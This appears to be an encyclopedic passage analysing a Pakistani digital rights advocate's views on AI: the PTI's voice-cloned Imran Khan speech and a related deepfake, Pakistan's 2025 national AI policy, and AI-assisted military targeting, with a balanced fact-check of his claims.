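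No court is known to have ruled on whether the 2025 amendments are constitutional. Journalists and lawyers challenged them within weeks, and the Islamabad High Court asked the Attorney General to assist it, but Azeem found petitions still pending in several high courts a year later. Courts have sometimes helped individuals. In July 2025 an Islamabad court ordered 27 journalists' YouTube channels blocked at the investigation agency's request, but Khilji says appeals later led to the suspension of some of those orders.

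Mazari and Chattha have had less success. On 3 May 2026, their hundredth day in prison, Khilji wrote that there was no sign of a date for their appeals. The Islamabad High Court has since adjourned their requests to suspend the sentences, according to an undated notice from the Pakistan Press Foundation. The Express Tribune's *IHC reserves verdict on Imaan plea maintainability* (2026) reported that in late July the court was still considering whether it could hear a plea from Mazari.

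## His views on artificial intelligence

In his best-known comment on artificial intelligence, made in December 2023, Khilji praised a jailed politician's party for using AI to get around a ban on its rallies. He was more critical in two later Dawn columns, the first about Pakistan's national AI policy and the second about AI in war.

### Imran Khan's cloned voice

Imran Khan, a former prime minister, had been in jail since August 2023, and his party, the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies. On 17 December it held one online instead. Towards the end of the nearly five-hour event, supporters heard a four-minute speech in an AI-generated clone of Khan's voice.

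Butt (2023) gives the party's account of how it made the speech. Khan sent shorthand notes through his lawyers, and the party expanded them into his usual rhetorical style. It then turned the text into audio with a tool from the AI company ElevenLabs that can copy a voice from recordings. Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the party played the audio over old footage of Khan. Jibran Ilyas, who led the project from Chicago, said the party wanted listeners to feel that Khan was there, but that it also told them the voice was AI-generated and based on his notes.

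Khilji told The Nation, for *In the “Year of Elections,” Is AI on the Ballot?*, that Imran Khan's AI-generated speech was "pretty innovative" and an effective way around the persecution of Khan's party. He had already told Al Jazeera that it marked "a new point in the use of technology in Pakistani politics", a comment quoted in DailyAI's *Imprisoned ex-PM Imran Khan appears via AI-generated rally* (2023). He was impressed by the political use of the technology, which let Khan address voters even though the state had imprisoned him.

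The rally reached a large audience despite restrictions on major social media platforms. VOA's *Jailed Pakistani ex-PM delivers rare AI-crafted speech to online election rally* (2023) gives an estimate of 1.5 million views, while DailyAI gives one of more than five million across several platforms. The monitoring group NetBlocks said the restrictions lasted nearly seven hours, but the PTA denied any disruption.

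Khilji told Al Jazeera that the speech was "in the words of" Khan, but this is not quite right, because the party expanded Khan's notes. With a voice clone, a party can publish sentences its leader has never read. Politicians often use speechwriters, but they normally see the text before they deliver it.

Khilji also warned that people could use AI to spread disinformation and manipulate elections. Dawn's *Collecting dust* (2024), a column by a technology lawyer, repeated this warning on 9 February, the day after Pakistan's general election. AI Incident Database's *Incident 648* describes a recording from 7 February in which Khan appeared to urge his supporters to boycott the vote. It was apparently a deepfake, generated or altered with AI. VOA reports that a fake AI clip with the same message drew more than 175,000 views on X, although the PTI's official account dismissed it.

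Khilji was right about the method, but a view count does not show that anyone stayed at home because of the clip. The PTI's own experiment may have made the fake more believable. Supporters had learned to expect an AI version of Khan, so they could no longer dismiss a recording just because he was in jail. Fortune (2024) reported that the party used his cloned voice again for a victory speech after the election. Labelling the voice as AI is honest, but it does little against forgers, who can copy the label too. Being able to check a clip against the party's official accounts protects listeners better.

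### Pakistan's national AI policy

The federal cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Policy on 31 July 2025, and Khilji responded five weeks later in *Governing AI* (2025). He called the policy "a welcome step", given the growing use and risks of AI, but listed what he thought it had missed. The official text, the Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), supports most of his objections, but not all.

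The policy is mainly a plan for economic development. It reserves at least 30% of the research fund run by Ignite, a state technology fund, for AI. It also promises centres of excellence in the main cities, 3,000 postgraduate scholarships a year, and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision. Khilji reported a target of training up to a million people by 2030. The policy is inconsistent about the deadline. At its planned rate of 200,000 people a year, training a million would take five years, but its table of targets sets a deadline of 2027.

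Khilji doubted that Pakistan was ready for such plans. The policy would bring AI into basic education by 2026, but he cited reports that 1,482 government schools in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa had no computer lab. He also pointed to a three-week shutdown of mobile internet in Balochistan that August. The shutdown is the more telling example because the same state that was promising to spread AI had ordered it.

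#### Data protection and surveillance

His strongest objection was that Pakistan had no data protection law. The policy would create an AI Directorate under a national data protection commission to regulate AI, but that commission could not exist until Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Bill. *Collecting dust* had pointed out the same flaw in the 2023 draft, so the ministry had well over a year to correct it.

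Khilji feared that AI public services would increase surveillance. He cited a plan for "E-khidmat" (e-service) centres that would use AI chatbots, but the ministry's text contains no such plan. He did not mention a more worrying part of the text, which lists as one of its measures of progress a system for real-time data sharing between the tax authority, the national identity database, the health sector, schools and ministries. Such a system could help the government deliver services, but without a data protection law it could also let officials assemble a detailed file on almost anyone.

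He also complained that the policy had no provisions on human rights risk assessments. This is only partly fair, because the policy requires impact assessments for "high-impact" AI systems, though it does not require them to cover human rights specifically. It also requires human oversight in high-risk situations, a public register of the AI systems that government uses, and audits with a means of redress. UNDP's *Digital Governance and the Social Contract* counts only two references to human rights in the policy and none to the Constitution.

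The larger problem is enforcement. Digital Rights Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025), an analysis Khilji quoted, notes that the policy does not define "high risk" and that no binding law backs its safeguards. The policy also lacks the risk categories of the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets stricter rules for others.

#### Fake news and deepfakes of women

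The AI Directorate would issue guidelines on disinformation and fake news. Khilji thought this threatened free expression and wanted Parliament to debate it first. He also noted that the policy ignores PECA, whose 2025 amendments had already given a social media regulator power over false information. The policy gives the directorate no power to punish anyone or remove posts, so the immediate danger is smaller than under PECA. But Digital Rights Foundation also objected that the policy does not define "disinformation" or "fake news", and officials could later base binding rules on these terms.

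Khilji wanted the policy to address AI-generated abuse of women. He quoted a Pakistani man who said at an event that men once threw acid at women to destroy their lives, but now needed only an AI-generated video. The policy promises training for marginalised women and measures against gender bias in AI systems, but does not mention deepfakes.

This request is in some tension with his fear of rules on fake news, since any rule against deepfakes also requires someone to decide what is fake. The tension is smaller if the rule covers only sexual images made without the person's consent, because an official can then act on a victim's complaint without judging whether a political statement is true. Khilji did not propose a specific rule.

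#### Water and languages

Khilji wrote that a large AI data centre can use up to five million gallons of water a day, about as much as a town of 50,000 people, and that over 80% of Pakistanis face water scarcity. He wanted every data centre proposal to include an environmental impact assessment. His figure is an upper limit, and water use depends heavily on a centre's size and cooling system, which is a good reason to assess each project separately. The policy would expand and link the country's data centres without discussing their water use. But he went too far in writing that the policy "completely ignores" their climate risks, because it includes general commitments to protect the environment throughout the life of an AI system.

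He also asked for specific provisions on AI models in Urdu, Sindhi, Punjabi, Pashto, Seraiki and Balochi. The policy lists "Local Large Language Models" among its measures of progress, but sets no number, names no languages and assigns the work to no one. The drafting committee included the head of a language engineering centre in Lahore, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the omission.

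#### Who was consulted

Khilji said that the process had left out civil society, digital rights experts, environmentalists, the media, and the health and education sectors. Aneel Salman, who chaired the policy committee, had given the opposite account a month earlier. In *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all*, Salman (2025) wrote that the policy "did not emerge from behind closed doors" and described a committee drawn from government, technology firms, universities, civil society and the armed forces. He said outside bodies had also taken part, including the PTA, provincial technology boards, the mobile operator Jazz, Google and UNESCO.

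The committee's published membership shows that Khilji was wrong about health and education. It includes the director of a health data centre, several university researchers and a representative of the Higher Education Commission. No member is listed as coming from a digital rights group or the armed forces, although one is listed without an affiliation. Salman's article doesn't name any civil society organisations either.

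Civil society and the media had at least one chance to discuss the draft, at a meeting UNESCO and Jazz hosted in Islamabad. United Nations Pakistan's *Media Update* (2025) said the meeting's conclusions would feed into "ongoing consultations". The announcement is dated 24 July, a week before the cabinet approved the policy, which left little time for changes. The Digital Rights Foundation had published detailed feedback on the draft in 2023, but it still says the government excluded civil society from the core consultation.

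The consultation was broader than Khilji claimed, but it favoured officials, companies and technical experts over the groups most likely to object. His complaint about transparency is sound, because the ministry did not disclose in the policy who commented, how often it consulted them or what it changed as a result.

His objection that the policy had "no legislative basis" was less convincing, because governments often adopt development plans without a vote in Parliament. The objection is stronger for the parts that would bind people, such as penalties for breaking AI security standards, which would need legislation. The policy also creates an AI Council to oversee its implementation, but the council has no basis in law. Its planned members include one expert from civil society and one from citizen advocacy groups, which would partly answer Khilji's complaint if the government appoints independent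 people.

#### Since the policy was approved

Progress on regulation appears slow. The AI Directorate was due by 2026 under the policy, but in May of that year an opinion article in The Express Tribune still described Pakistan as deploying AI "without any clearly defined rules". It cited the lack of a dedicated regulator and of a legal framework for data privacy, which suggests that the data protection bill had still not become law. The Pakistan Digital Authority, created under a 2025 act, may take over some of the directorate's work, since the OECD lists it as responsible for oversight and standards in data governance and AI.

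### AI in war

In his Dawn column *AI on the battlefield*, published on 12 April 2026, Khilji argued that militaries were using AI to choose targets with too little care, and that the companies supplying it shared the blame for civilian deaths.

Khilji's column wrongly describes AI as a tool that uses "large swathes of data called large language models". A large language model is a program trained on text, not a body of data, and many AI systems are not language models. One of his main examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that he says scores people from zero to 100 on data such as family ties and intercepted calls. A system can do that without a language model.

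#### Automation bias

His most important warning was that soldiers could come to rely on AI despite mistranslations and faulty pattern-matching. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. His main examples were Lavender and another Israeli system, Gospel, which suggests targets to strike. He also cited an Associated Press investigation that he said had linked AI-based targeting to the wrongful killing of civilians, including a Lebanese family.

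He could have cited better evidence for automation bias. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target Lavender had marked. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be true, because a rule requiring human review achieves little if the reviewer has only 20 seconds.

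Supporters of these systems argue that software can sort far more images and intercepted messages than people can, which leaves analysts more time for difficult cases. It could also warn them when a school or hospital is near a target. Commanders should make fewer mistakes that harm civilians if they use the time saved to check each target more carefully, but they could make many more if they use it to strike more targets.

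#### Pakistan in 2008 and Iran in 2026

Khilji wrote that the United States was already using AI to help find targets in Pakistan in 2008, which made the country a "testing laboratory". He was referring to "signature strikes", drone attacks on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose identity was often unknown. He named no source for the claim about AI, and his dates conflict, since he blamed the Obama administration, which took office in January 2009. The Pentagon did not set up Project Maven, its best-known programme for analysing drone video with AI, until 2017, so people probably did most of this work in 2008.

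If so, the example weakens his argument. He wrote that the Americans treated any "military age males" as legitimate targets and killed many civilians as a result. People can apply a crude rule like that without AI, so the danger would have existed even without the software.

Khilji also wrote that AI had enabled the United States to kill more than 200 schoolgirls in Iran in 2026. He gave no source for the number and did not explain what the AI had done. A strike can hit a school because of an old map, a human error or a deliberate decision, so the deaths alone do not show that AI played a part.

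#### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

Khilji called it "a problem" that the EU AI Act makes an exception for military AI. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This leaves a gap, because the laws of war do not impose the detailed duties on testing, documentation and human oversight that the act sets for high-risk civilian systems. Supporters of the exemption usually argue that national security is the responsibility of each member state, and that the laws of war already apply to every attack, whatever technology an army uses. Ending the exemption would have done little in the cases Khilji described, because the EU cannot regulate how Israeli or American forces choose targets abroad.

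#### The companies

Khilji accused Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Palantir and others of supplying technology for what he called Israel's genocide of Palestinians. Israel rejects the charge of genocide. He wrote that Microsoft provided cloud storage, translation and other AI services to Israel's defence ministry, and that Google and Amazon shared a $1.2 billion government contract called Project Nimbus. He accused the companies of double standards because many had withdrawn from Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The comparison has some force, but Western sanctions had made much ordinary business with Russia illegal, and Israel faced no similar sanctions.

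The companies dispute parts of this account. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. Microsoft had cut off some services after reviewing their use in Gaza. Access Now praised this step, but Khilji was unimpressed that Microsoft had ended "one of many contracts". The two judgements are compatible, because Microsoft's response could be better than its competitors' and still fall short of what human rights due diligence requires.

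He used a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon to show why voluntary restraint fails. He wrote that Anthropic refused terms the Pentagon wanted in a military contract, and that OpenAI eagerly signed one. He concluded that in a competitive market one company's ethical stand "can quickly be overrun by another company". This is a good argument for rules that apply to every supplier.

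Khilji wrote that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) principles "bind" companies to carry out due diligence, but they bind only GNI's members. The principles focus on free expression and privacy, so they are more relevant to surveillance data stored in a company's cloud than to an air strike. He also overstated the law when he wrote that international human rights law binds companies. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, and the UN Guiding Principles he cited are not themselves legally binding on companies.

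When Khilji publicly accused Microsoft and Google of inadequate due diligence, he was vice chair of GNI's board. Both companies belong to GNI, and the board judges their assessments. His criticism does not conflict with his role there, because civil society representatives join GNI partly to put pressure on companies. But Microsoft or Google could reasonably ask whether he had already made up his mind about their next assessments. The column cited GNI's principles as a standard for the companies but identified him only as director of Bolo Bhi. It should also have mentioned his GNI post.
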